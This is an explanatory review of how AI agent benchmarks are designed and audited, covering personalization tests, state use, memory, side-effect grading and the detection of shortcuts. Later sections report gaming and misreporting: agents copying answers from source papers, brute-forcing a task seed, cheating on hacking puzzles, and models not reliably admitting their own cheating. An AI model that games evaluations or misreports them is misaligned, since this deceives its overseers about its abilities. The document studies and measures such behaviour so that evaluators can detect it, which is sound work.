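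*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a Chinese AI assistant, each paired with a short profile of the user. The profile covers seven things, including age group, schooling, region and how often the user likes or dislikes answers. Seven assistants answered every request twice, once with the profile and once without. A judge then chose between the answers, sometimes with access to the profile and sometimes without.

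The judge preferred the answer written without the user's profile in 62.5% of comparisons when it was not shown the profile, and in 54.8% when it was. This drop of 7.7 percentage points suggests that the assistants had tailored their answers to the users. But any text about a user might make a judge more tolerant of an answer written for a particular person.

To check this, Hong and colleagues gave the judge a scrambled profile instead, and the shift fell by 57%, from 7.7 points to about 3.3. So about 4.4 points depended on the judge having the right user's details. Without this control, the effect of matching the answer to the user would have seemed about three-quarters larger than it was.

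The assistants therefore did use the profiles to some extent, but this didn't help them on average. Even when the judge had the user's real profile, it chose the personalized answer only 45.2% of the time. One reason may be that six of the seven assistants tended to shorten their answers when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less the judge favored them. GPT-5.5, which didn't tend to shorten its answers, was also the only assistant whose personalized answers won in every group of users. Shortening every answer is a reaction to having a profile, whatever the profile contains. Measuring how much of the change came from this reaction would require giving the assistants scrambled profiles too, but the reported control scrambles only the judge's copy.

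The average also depends on the mix of users in the benchmark. The judge preferred personalized answers for users who often give feedback of both kinds (62.8%) and for critical users (61.3%), but not for users who give little feedback (38.1%) or almost none (39.5%). The last two groups make up about two-thirds of the sample. With every group weighted equally, the judge preferred personalized answers 49.9% of the time.

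All these percentages are predictions, because the judge was a model trained on real users' choices between answers. Hong and colleagues tested it on 800 pairs for which they knew the user's choice. It picked the same answer as the user 76.9% of the time without the profile and 81.9% with it, compared with 82.7% for human annotators. An empty placebo profile changed its accuracy by 0.1 points, and reversing all seven facts changed it by 7.3 points, so the judge was responding to the profile's content. Most of the gain came from pairs that differed in style. The evidence therefore mainly concerns the style of an assistant's answers, and is little help in judging whether an agent would book the right restaurant.

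### Removals that take away too much

*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, with an agent's success rate rising from 19% to 45% when the persona was removed. The experiment can't show that the persona strongly affects the agent, despite this large increase.

The benchmark takes existing programming tasks and adds a simulated user with demands of their own. A first-time contributor to a project, for example, may want the agent to keep its changes separate from work already in progress and explain the repair. The user reveals these demands during the session, and the agent has to satisfy both the original software tests and the checks on the demands. The researchers ran 100 tasks with GPT-6 Luna under three conditions:

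| Condition | Passed the software tests | Passed the persona checks | Passed everything required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demands revealed one at a time | 24% | 50% | 19% |
| All demands in the first message | 26% | 51% | 20% |
| No persona | 45% | No checks | 45% |

The last condition removed the profile along with the extra demands, the feedback on them and the checks that grade them, so the agent had less to do and fewer ways to fail. The extra checks explain only 5 of the 26 points, the difference between 24% and 19%. The other 21 come from the software tests, which were the same throughout, so the added work seems to have interfered with the programming. However, a list of extra demands not tied to any persona might have had the same effect.

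Part of the gap also comes from how the designers chose the tasks. They looked for tasks that GPT-6 Luna passed in their original form and failed with the persona, then used the same model for this comparison.

A removal test of the persona would change only the user's description and manner, and keep the demands and their checks. The effect would probably be small, because the user states every demand and the agent has nothing to infer. PersonaCodeBench measures whether an agent can meet a particular person's stated requirements while writing correct code. A low combined score can come from the code alone. When the user was a designer, the agent passed four of the five persona checks that produced a result but passed no task, because the software failed in all nine valid runs.

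*ContextAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment with an assistant that follows its user's day through smart glasses and earphones and decides whether to offer help. The assistant made the right decision 87.4% of the time with personas and 80.6% without them. However, the researchers withheld personas in training as well as testing, so they were comparing two differently trained models. The drop therefore combines the effect of training without personas with the effect of not having them during testing.

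Their results for untrained models come closer to isolating the effect of the persona. Adding personas to the prompts of three small models raised accuracy by 0, 1.7 and 4.4 points. These smaller gains are also inconclusive, since a small model may need training before it can use a persona. The missing comparison is between the trained assistant's results with the right persona and its results with someone else's.

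### Tasks in which the persona decides the action

A benchmark can avoid some of these problems if the persona determines what the agent should do and nothing else in the task reveals it. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 2,460 tasks built this way. It uses persona in the role-playing sense, so the agent receives a profile with hundreds of details and acts as that person. One detail might be that the person is vegan. The agent orders a meal from a restaurant website, and a program checks the ingredients of everything in the order. The task instructions don't mention veganism or that this is a test.

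The same errand can also appear as a questionnaire, a conversation or a desktop app. In the conversation, the other party keeps suggesting animal products, such as salmon for just one night. The benchmark uses programs for 78.5% of its checks and model judges mostly for conversations.

Before accepting a task, the designers search everything the agent can read for the name of the trait or a label that gives away the right choice. A dish can list its ingredients but can't be tagged as the right one. The designers also calculate how often an agent could pass without reading the options. The vegan questionnaire has three questions, each with two plant-based dishes and two meat dishes, so random answers pass one time in eight. Human reviewers then look for problems that a program would miss, such as a right answer that is also the cheapest. They sent back about half of the 3,882 candidate tasks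 at least once.

The best of 20 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks, and the weakest passed 50.5%. Scores this far above random guessing are good evidence that most of the agents act on their profiles. However, a model with no persona doesn't choose at random either, and may choose the bean curry because the dish seems healthy. On tasks about health and lifestyle, the median score was 100% in three of the four formats, and some of that could come from choices the models would make without a persona. The designers already choose an opposite value for every trait when they write a task, so they could run the same errand with a meat-eater's profile to see whether the order changes.

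An agent that passes a questionnaire about a persona can still fail the same errand in a desktop app. On 140 errands available in all four formats, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 120 of the questionnaires but failed 37 of those 120 errands in the desktop app. It passed all four formats on 37.9% of the errands. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80.0% and 89.3% of the errands in each format and 64.3% in all four. Some of the app failures are probably misplaced clicks rather than failures to use the persona. Testing whether the agent can order a dish when told exactly which one would distinguish the two.

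*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the other sense of persona, in which the agent serves a user. Agents operate an emulated Android phone and receive vague requests such as "order lunch for me today". The agent can't see the user's profile, but it gets a log of what the user has done on the phone, with times and places, and can ask a simulated user who knows the profile. Agents that did well on clear instructions fell below 50% on vague ones.

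This comparison used different tasks, so the vague ones may have been harder for other reasons. On personalized tasks, 93.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came from asking badly or applying only part of a preference, which suggests that operating the phone was rarely the problem. A pass is harder to interpret, because the agent could have learned the preference from the log or from the user. To test whether the log was necessary, a designer would have to remove it and also stop the simulated user from revealing the preferences it contained.

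The benchmark also contains 64 tasks in which the user makes no request, and these come close to a swap test. Each situation occurs with four users: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. For example, when the user arrives at the office in the morning, the agent may have to order coffee, ask first or do nothing, depending on that person's routine. An agent that always does the same thing still gets credit in the success rate for users whose routines happen to match. Scoring the four versions together, like twin tasks, would prevent this wherever the routines differ.

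In both benchmarks, a designer or a model wrote the persona and decided what followed from it. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes a task whose answers come from recorded behaviour. The benchmark starts with 200 synthetic users, built by resampling the social-media histories of groups of about ten similar people. The agent sees a user's history up to a given point and ranks 16 posts, one of which the user responded to soon afterwards. The score is highest if the agent ranks that post first, and zero if it ranks the post below fifth.

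Ranking the posts at random would score about 18% on average, if the post is the only right answer. The eight systems tested scored between 25.2% and 35.3%, only somewhat better than chance. These scores don't establish that the systems used the history, because some posts appeal to nearly everyone. Ranking the same posts with another user's history would show how much of the score depends on having the right history.

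### When the persona changes the request or the screen

Personas can lower an agent's score even when it has nothing to personalize. In *PersonaCUABench*, average completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% when a simulated person rewrote them. The agent never saw the person's profile, so the drop can't be due to a failure to use it.

The researchers then showed GPT-6 Astra the profiles and ran the rewritten requests again. Completion fell by 2.7 points on tasks that involved finding information and rose by 2.8 on tasks that involved taking an action, though the uncertainty range for the rise includes zero. This is unsurprising, because the rewritten requests sometimes lacked details about the task, such as which items to compare, and knowing that the user is a retired teacher doesn't supply them. Requiring the agent to ask a question first didn't help either.

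In about 60% of the runs that lost points, the agent worked on what the user mentioned but got it wrong. In another 11.2%, the user had asked the agent to stop early, for example to prepare an offer and wait for approval before sending it. The agent did so, and the grader failed it for not sending the offer. If a persona can change the request, the pass criteria have to change too, because a grader that checks the original instruction will penalize an agent for doing what the user asked.

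Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, used personas to fill each user's phone with posts and other content matching that user's interests. They then gave six openly available models the same request on different users' phones. The models passed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks overall, but they succeeded for every user on only 16.7% to 25.8%. Ordinary variation between runs would produce part of that gap. Steps on screens with personal content succeeded 7 to 15 percentage points less often than steps on screens that look the same for everyone. When the agent had to find something among the user's own content, the difference was 9 to 22 points.

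The request identified the item to find, so the agents didn't have to infer a preference. They had trouble finding the item among other people's posts. A swap test that replaces everything on the user's phone could therefore change the pass rate just by making items easier or harder to find. All six models were fairly small, and stronger agents may have less trouble with this.

### Using the persona when it doesn't apply

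An agent that books a steakhouse for a vegetarian user has used the persona too little, which researchers call under-personalization. Over-personalization is the opposite error, such as when the user is vegetarian and the agent therefore chooses a noodle bar for a client who loves steak.

A fact about the user can be relevant but unwelcome. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's earlier interest in cosmetic surgery. Their benchmark includes tasks in which the system should leave such facts out. The eight systems scored between 74.9% and 87.3% on general questions that needed no personalization. They scored lower, between 38.0% and 77.3%, when they had to avoid mentioning a sensitive event in the user's life.

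An agent can appear restrained because it knows nothing about the user and so has nothing to reveal. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 38.0% on the sensitive events when it read the user's full history and 60.2% when it worked from a short summary. It may have become more tactful, or the summary may have left the event out. Passing such a task is evidence of restraint only if the agent had the information.

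The same problem affects tasks in which the agent should not contact the user. When no message was needed, Claude Opus 4.8 acted correctly 89.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 between 42.5% and 48.0%, depending on how it accessed the history. An agent that did nothing would score highest on these tasks, so the results have to be compared with those from tasks in which a message would be useful, such as when the user hasn't answered a close friend. On those, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53.4% and GPT-5.5 between 31.6% and 44.4%, so Claude's higher score when no message was needed did not come only from passivity.

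### Model judges can reverse the error

A program can check which restaurant the agent booked, but it can't easily check whether a written answer overemphasizes the user's diet, so benchmarks often use a model to judge that. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested five such judges on 403 scenarios. Each scenario has a conversation history, a new request and two answers, one that uses the history properly and one with a single deliberate error.

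In one scenario, a user first accepts only online events and later says that a mix of online and in-person events would be better. An answer still restricted to online events relies on a preference the user has given up. The judge sees one answer at a time and classifies its use of the history as correct, too little or too much.

On the part of the benchmark that people also judged, they correctly identified 94.4% of the under-personalized answers, and the best model identified 63.9%. Overall, the model judges labeled 26.6% of under-personalized answers as using the history too much, which is the opposite of the actual problem. A developer who trusted that label would make the assistant use the user's preferences less when it should use them more.

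Marking the relevant parts of the conversation for the judges helped only slightly. The judges could find the user's preference but had trouble deciding how much it should count. Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different method. They asked 18 general-purpose models to pick the answer a real user had preferred, without giving them a profile. The models were right only 55% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

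A useless judge can still detect a high share of errors. One judge, Kimi K2.5, recognized 66.5% of the errors. A program that called every answer over-personalized would have scored 67.7%, because some answers overuse one fact and underuse another, and Liu and colleagues accept either verdict for those. That program would also have marked every correct answer as an error, while Kimi K2.5 wrongly marked 24.6% of them. The judges in this study are older than the best models of December 2026, which may do better. A builder can test this by running the intended judge on the same answers.

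### What to require before calling it personalization

A builder who wants to claim that a benchmark measures personalization should first run a swap test on all the tasks, using the profile of another user who needs something different. The grader continues to expect what suits the original user. Then

personalization effect = score with the right profile − score with another user's profile

The invented agent passed 72% of the dinner tasks with the right persona and 60% without it. If it passes 45% with another user's profile, the personalization effect is 27 points. The agent would then do worse with the wrong profile than with none, which suggests that it follows whatever profile it is given. If it instead passed 70% with the wrong profile, nearly all of its 72% would come from something other than knowing this user.

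Several other conditions should hold before the builder publishes the score under that name:

- The profile decides something visible in the agent's action, and a program checks it where possible. The user doesn't state the preference in the request.
- Some tasks require the agent to ignore a preference that it knows about. The report gives their score separately, since an agent that never personalizes will do well on them.
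- If a model judges the answers, it sees the profile. The builder has tested it against people on answers that use the profile correctly, too little and too much, and reports how often it rejects the correct ones.
- The results appear by type of user as well as in total, so that a gain for one group can't hide a loss for another.

A benchmark that doesn't meet these conditions may still be useful under a more modest name. PersonaCodeBench, for example, can measure how well agents meet stated requirements.

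## Evidence on whether agents use the state

An agent that books dinner during the user's work call may never have opened the calendar, or it may have seen the call and booked the table anyway. The wrong booking looks the same in both cases. Recent experiments that distinguish these failures found that agents often don't look up the relevant information, and often fail to act on it when they do.

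### Facts an agent never reads and facts it overlooks

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares each write, an action that changes the environment, with what the agent had seen by then. A write can be wrong because the agent never acquired a fact it needed, or because it overlooked one that had already appeared in the run. In one example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart already holds three other items. An agent that orders the whole cart without checking it buys those too.

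They sampled 30 failed runs of GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and AppWorld (errands across nine simulated apps):

| Benchmark | Never acquired the fact | Overlooked it | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The AppWorld counts are more convincing than the ALFWorld ones, because a model read each AppWorld run and picked the main cause. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from every app, deleted it from one and never checked the others. For ALFWorld, a script assigned causes by matching phrases. It counted a fact as overlooked whenever the agent saw the object it needed but didn't pick it up, clean it or put it in the right place. Some of those agents may have planned badly instead, so the count of 20 is probably too high. The AppWorld share is also uncertain, since 11 of only 30 runs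 (37%) is compatible with a true share between about 22% and 54%.

Better evidence comes from a remedy the researchers tested. Before each write, a second agent looked up missing facts and pointed out earlier ones that conflicted with the planned action. On AppWorld's harder tasks, this raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 42.0% to 62.6%. Having the model criticize its own planned writes did not help, so extra thinking alone doesn't explain the gain. Extra reading alone doesn't explain it either. On the standard tasks, telling the agent to survey the environment at the start changed its success rate from 63.7% to 61.9%, while the full method raised it to 78.0%. A grader that gave credit for every record opened would therefore reward reading even when it didn't help the agent complete the task.

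Agents can ignore the state even when every message includes an accurate summary of it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested agents on projects, such as a company purchase, whose steps the user requested one at a time. When Qwen3-235B did not reason before each reply and had only the conversation to work from, it completed 38% of projects without error. An exact checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps raised this to 55%, and telling the agent what the checklist implied for the current request raised it to 84%. In one run with the checklist, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained. The agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then ordered the certificate again. Letting the model reason before each reply narrowed these differences.

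A program that blocked wrong actions raised the agent's success rate to 98%, but this is not evidence that the agent used the state, because an agent that remembered nothing and carried out every request would have scored 99% with the same program. Similarly, a booking app that refuses clashing reservations could hide an agent's failure to track existing reservations.

### When the answer is in plain view

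Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, it was a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The researchers counted the solution as seen if the file's name or the command appeared in something the agent read, and as used if the agent then referred to it in a command of its own.

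| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it | Score of gpt-oss-120b without and with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% | 44.5% → 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% | 45.9% → 46.9% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | At most 6.3% | 40.5% → 43.1% |

The ranges cover three models. A judge model read what two of the agents wrote after seeing a solution and found no case in which they suspected a trap, so suspicion doesn't explain why the agents used the solutions so rarely. Usually their reasoning either never mentioned the solution or mentioned it in passing. gpt-oss-120b passed 82% of the Terminal-Bench tasks when prompted to run the file, so inability doesn't explain the rare use either.

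A reachable answer therefore inflates a score only when the agent notices it, uses it and would otherwise have failed. BenchJack's audits showed how high a score an agent could get by exploiting a flaw. In this experiment, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose by only 1.0 to 11.4 points when it could reach a complete solution to every task.

The leak can still distort a comparison. On the original Terminal-Bench, GLM-4.7 scored 44.6% and gpt-oss-120b 44.5%. With the solutions present, they scored 62.0% and 55.9%, so a leaderboard would show GLM-4.7 six points ahead of an agent that roughly matched it without the leak. The effect may also grow as agents improve. With a larger reasoning budget, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 37% of Terminal-Bench runs, up from 11%. All the tested models are much weaker than the best agents of December 2026.

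This is further evidence that a fact can appear in the trajectory without the agent using it. But the rates don't apply to calendars, because the agents had no reason to expect a solution file, while an assistant booking dinner would be expected to look for appointments.

### Passing a task and knowing the environment

*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' knowledge of the environment separately from their task success. Its method, Task2Quiz, uses 30 text games with rooms, containers and locks. An agent first attempts a set of tasks that together cover the rooms and objects it can reach. It then takes a quiz on where things are, how the rooms connect, which key fits which lock, and whether a box is open or locked. The benchmark has 224 tasks and 1,967 questions.

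A program works out the answers from the game's own data. It also checks whether the agent had a chance to learn each fact. If the agent never entered the kitchen, for example, the program marks a question about an apple there as unanswerable. These are the results for agents that kept their full history:

| Model | Tasks passed | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.8% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.8% | 54.3% |
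| GLM-4.6 | 61.2% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4% | 58.6% |

An agent can succeed at a task without knowing the relevant facts, for example by trying every key in a door and never learning which one fits. It can also know where everything is and still plan badly. A task also requires only the facts along one route. The models answered 63% to 68% of the location questions correctly but only 28% to 44% of those about properties such as whether a box was locked. An agent often learns whether a box is locked only by trying to open it.

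The scoring may explain part of the pattern, though. The model that passed the fewest tasks got the highest quiz score. An agent that explores less leaves more questions unanswerable, and the published formula appears to give it credit for recognizing them. If so, an agent that did nothing and answered "I can't know" to every question could score very well. Reporting separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions would show how much this affects the results.

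In the dinner task, a tester could ask "When is the user's call on Friday?" after the booking, since asking earlier would prompt the agent to check the calendar. A correct answer would show that the agent knew the time of the call, but not that this affected the booking. Similarly, EnactToM found that on its hard tasks, agents could often report what their partners knew but rarely completed the task.

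### When the agent should not look

Reading a record usually takes only time, but opening a message may send a read receipt, and a laboratory test may use up the only sample. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) uses 60 short stories about time travel to test whether agents notice such side effects. The agent may read records and then go back to change the past, but it can't change anything that a record has already shown it.

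In one story, a dance troupe must drive to the right parade gate with a dragon's head on its van, but it forgets the head 70% of the time. A public notice names the gate, and a photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was left behind. The agent should read the notice, ignore the photo, and go back to load the head, which always works. If the agent checks the photo first, its chance of success falls to 30%, because it can no longer load the head once the photo shows it was left behind.

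Thirty of the stories contain a trap record like this photo:

| Model | Read the trap record | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |
| Best possible policy | 0% | 91% |

When a different rule made reading harmless, every model except GPT-4o-mini succeeded 94% of the time, matching the best possible policy. The trap rule therefore caused most of their failures. With a reminder under every record that reading it could make some changes impossible, trap readings fell to between 1% and 6% for the two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna. These models could work out the consequence but often didn't without a reminder.

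The other stories prevent an agent from succeeding just by reading less. In 15 of them, it must read a particular record to act well. In those stories, an agent that reads nothing succeeds 50% of the time and one that reads everything succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 96% for the best policy. The stories are artificial, and a language model helped write and check them, so the rates are weak evidence about real apps. But the design can be used to test whether an agent chooses what to read or follows a fixed habit.

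### Whether stored memory improves later work

Unlike a calendar, stored memory depends on what the agent saved in earlier sessions. To measure the effect of this memory, Xue and colleagues built PAST-Bench, which has 204 episodes grouped into 26 sequences of related tasks. Each episode starts a new session, so the agent can use facts from earlier episodes only if it saved them.

In one sequence, the agent learns that outside observers may appear in meeting summaries but must not receive the original notes. A user later asks it to share a note "with the people who should receive it", without repeating the rule. The agent attempts this later task once with access to what it saved and once without, using the same prompt, tools, grader and random seed. Sequences also include control episodes and first attempts made before the agent has stored anything.

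Access to saved state raised the average score of all seven models tested, by 0.13 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain depended heavily on the kind of task:

| What the later task requires | Gain from saved state |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact or preference | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Replacing an old fact with a corrected one | 0.12 to 0.36 |
| Repeating a procedure with several steps | 0.03 to 0.19 |
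| Consulting a stored record at the right moment | 0.05 to 0.11 |

The last row is the most relevant to designers of personal assistants. In those tasks, the answer is in storage from the start, and a generic default gives a plausible wrong answer. The small gains suggest that agents often don't check storage, although scores without saved state were also higher there, leaving less room to improve. Also, a fifth of each score is for handling tool errors, and a run without errors gets all of it, so by the published formula an agent that does nothing could score 0.20.

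Memory can also make an agent worse. Using the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, the Agent-Zero framework scored 0.08 lower with its saved state than without it.

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MC-EvoBench*, test whether practice in the game Minecraft helps with a later task. Between practice and test, they reset the world and empty the agent's inventory. Only a specified record of the experience, such as a memory file, carries over. They compare agents that practised on related tasks, on unrelated tasks, on related tasks in shuffled order, or not at all. The table gives the share of stages passed in the new world:

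| Later task | No experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting with another kind of wood | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Making a different wooden tool | 32% | 20% | 16% | 24% |
| Making a different stone tool | 15% | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Related practice produced no reliable gain. On the wood task, agents with related practice scored 20 points higher than agents with unrelated practice, but no higher than agents with no experience. The unrelated memories probably lowered performance, so a comparison with only the unrelated-practice group would have made related practice look helpful.

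The experiment can't show that memory is useless either. Each condition had only five runs, and every 95% interval for the difference between related practice and the average of the other two kinds includes zero. On the wood task, the interval runs from −72 to +82 points. Agents also passed at most 15% of the stages during related practice, so they had few successes to remember. PAST-Bench tests an easier case, because its later tasks usually depend on a specific fact or procedure that the agent could have saved.

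The controls in the two benchmarks address different explanations for a gain:

| Benchmark | Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| PAST-Bench | The same task without saved state | The model or its tools would have done as well anyway. |
| PAST-Bench | An episode with the earlier information removed | The prompt gives the answer away. |
| PAST-Bench | Irrelevant or similar-looking memories | The agent matches familiar wording. |
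| PAST-Bench | Outdated memories | The agent repeats whatever it finds. |
| PAST-Bench | An incorrect procedure or the wrong source | The agent succeeds without the intended memory. |
| MC-EvoBench | A new world and an empty inventory | A leftover tool or a changed landscape helped. |
| MC-EvoBench | Unrelated practice | Any practice, or any extra text, helps. |
| MC-EvoBench | Related practice in shuffled order | The order of practice makes no difference. |
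| MC-EvoBench | Equal numbers of steps in the game | The agent had more time to practise. |

### Building task pairs from one calendar entry

State-dependent pairs are twin tasks in which the changed fact is part of the environment. For the dinner task, the designer can move the work call and leave everything else alone, including the free tables and their order. To make clashes unambiguous, suppose that every reservation lasts an hour. Two further copies, based on the controls above, test whether the agent responds to the right fact:

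| Copy | State | Right booking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The call runs from 6:30 to 7:30. | Noodle bar at 8:00 |
| Swapped | The call runs from 8:30 to 9:30. | Noodle bar at 7:00 |
| Irrelevant change | The call is as in the original, but Friday's lunch moves. | Noodle bar at 8:00 |
| Outdated memory | The call is as in the swapped copy, but the assistant's notes still give the old time. | Noodle bar at 7:00 |

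An agent that always books for eight passes the original task but fails the pair. An agent that picks at random among the five tables passes the pair 4% of the time, and one that knows the user's tastes but guesses the time passes 25% of the time. The irrelevant change detects agents that react to any difference in the calendar, and the outdated note detects agents that trust their memory over the current entry.

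The designer also has to change every other trace of the call, such as the invitation email and any reminder, but leave the deliberately outdated note unchanged. They must reset the phone and the assistant's memory between copies, or the agent may repeat its earlier booking.

If the agent books eight o'clock in the swapped copy, the designer can check the trajectory to see whether it opened Friday's calendar. An agent that never opened it probably didn't learn the call's new time. If the agent did open the calendar, the designer can rerun the task with the new time stated in the request. An agent that then books seven o'clock can use the new time but overlooked it in the calendar.

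### Checking for side effects

Suppose that in the original copy, the agent books the noodle bar at seven and moves the work call to Monday. A grader that checks only for a suitable restaurant and a free hour would pass it. To catch this, the designer can list every difference between the starting and final states and require

*R* ⊆ *D* ⊆ *R* ∪ *P*

Here *D* is the set of changes the agent made, *R* is the set it had to make, and *P* is the set of harmless changes it was allowed to make. For the dinner, *R* contains one booking at the noodle bar at the right time. *P* might contain the app's search history and a new calendar entry for the dinner, since a sensible assistant could add one. Moving the call is in neither set, so the run fails. Without the left half of the condition, an agent that did nothing would pass, because it would have no side effects.

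Comparing states misses changes that the agent later reverses. An agent could reserve all five tables, then cancel four, and the database would be correct even though the restaurants had received needless notices. The grader should therefore also check the log of actions. Zhang and colleagues compare each action with the state at the time it happened. They count it as an error if the agent repeats a finished step without being asked, performs a cancelled one, acts too early or does something the user didn't request. They also count missing steps and refusals to redo work when the user explicitly asks, so an agent can't score well by being overcautious.

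The log should include any read action that has side effects. For example, if opening a friend's message sends a read receipt, the bookings database will not show it.

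## Checking the runs and reporting the score

A benchmark can still contain shortcuts after its designer has tested and repaired it, so somebody should check the runs before quoting a score. But a suspicious run doesn't always mean the score is wrong, because the shortcut may not have affected it.

### Three links between a flaw and a misleading score

HackDetect, the method that Shao and colleagues developed for auditing completed runs, asks three questions in turn:

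1. Expose: did the benchmark leave within reach something that could replace the intended ability?
2. Exploit: did the agent use it?
3. Mislead: did the grader give credit for the result, so that the score overstates the ability?

The auditor keeps the task's specification, the trajectory, the agent's submission and the grader's record. HackDetect uses the specification to determine what the agent was allowed to use and what should have stayed hidden. It then searches the trajectory for events worth checking, such as an access to a private file, without deciding whether they matter. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, judges these events one at a time. It can read more of the saved files, but it can't run commands or regrade the work. It must support each link by citing an exact event, part of the submission or grader record, and a program rejects the verdict if the cited evidence doesn't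 exist.

Suppose a friend's message in the phone's inbox recommends the noodle bar at eight. This message is the exposure. If the agent read it and booked that table without opening the calendar or the notes about the user, the trajectory is evidence that the agent used the message, and the pass is the credit. If the agent opened the message only after booking, it did not use the message to choose the table, so the second link is missing and the pass stands.

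An agent can benefit from a flaw in a benchmark without doing anything. In WildClawBench, for example, an empty submission got full marks. HackDetect therefore records the agent's involvement separately, on a scale from "none" to "engineered". In one engineered case, which the researchers constructed as a test, an agent tried about 200,000 random seeds until it found the one used to generate the task, then chose the best option in every round. The designer has to fix the grader to stop empty submissions from scoring, and the task generator to stop agents from finding the seed.

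### Measuring the gap

When a fair comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure the damage as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

where *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) is the score on the same task without it. The second score can come from a rerun after a repair, for example. The judge model never estimates it, so many confirmed shortcuts have no gap. The researchers report five:

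| Case | With the shortcut | Without it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench: empty submission | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| *EdgeBench*: solution moved into an unchecked folder | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 |
| *EdgeBench*: hidden values recovered from feedback | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 |
| MLS-Bench: variables listed after their causes | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: answers copied from source papers | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 |

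These figures show how bad a shortcut can be, not how much shortcuts inflate a typical benchmark score. The MLS-Bench case was another constructed test. The Frontier Science comparison is the weakest because it compares runs that closely matched a source paper with runs that didn't, and the two groups may also have differed in persistence or skill. Rerunning the tasks with the papers blocked would provide better evidence.

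### What an audit of 2,385 runs found

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. The share with a confirmed problem varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Share with a confirmed problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (research questions) | 494 | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, suspicious runs only | 106 | 21.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro, suspicious runs only | 130 | 10.8% |
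| Terminal-Bench, suspicious runs only | 52 | 7.7% |
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 111 | 4.5% |
| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0% |

Four other groups of runs also had no confirmed problems, but all four came from private test suites at Tencent, where some of the researchers work, so outsiders can't check them. Five groups, including the three marked in the table, contained only runs that someone had already flagged as suspicious, so their percentages don't estimate how common shortcuts are in those benchmarks. Groups also differed in how the judge was set up and how people reviewed its verdicts.

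The Frontier Science figure covers only passing runs. Two models made 960 attempts and passed 494 (51%). Without the 331 misleading passes, 163 remain, or 17% of all attempts.

To test HackDetect's reliability, the researchers labelled 53 Frontier Science runs by hand and found that the agent had copied from the source paper in 38 of them. HackDetect flagged 31 runs, 29 of them correctly, for a precision of 29/31 = 0.94 and a recall of 29/38 = 0.76. It missed more copied answers (nine) than it wrongly flagged genuine ones (two), which suggests that 67.0% is too low.

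HackDetect's high precision may not hold on benchmarks where shortcuts are rare. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. With the same error rates on 50 runs that used a shortcut and 950 runs without one, it would flag about 38 of the former and 158 of the latter, so only about one flag in five would be correct. Twelve runs are too few to estimate the rate of wrong flags well, and HackDetect's labels matched the human labels on all 21 labelled runs from MLS-Bench. Still, a person should confirm the flags before anyone removes a passing result.

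The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also combines model reviewers with human checks. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, comparing the verdicts of several models, and giving the reviewers the intended solution. Asking agents whether they cheated is not a substitute for these checks, because AISI found that models did not reliably report their own cheating.

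### How much cheating inflates scores in practice

The security company Dreadnode measured cheating by 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking puzzles (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of their attempts, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, and only one model never cheated.

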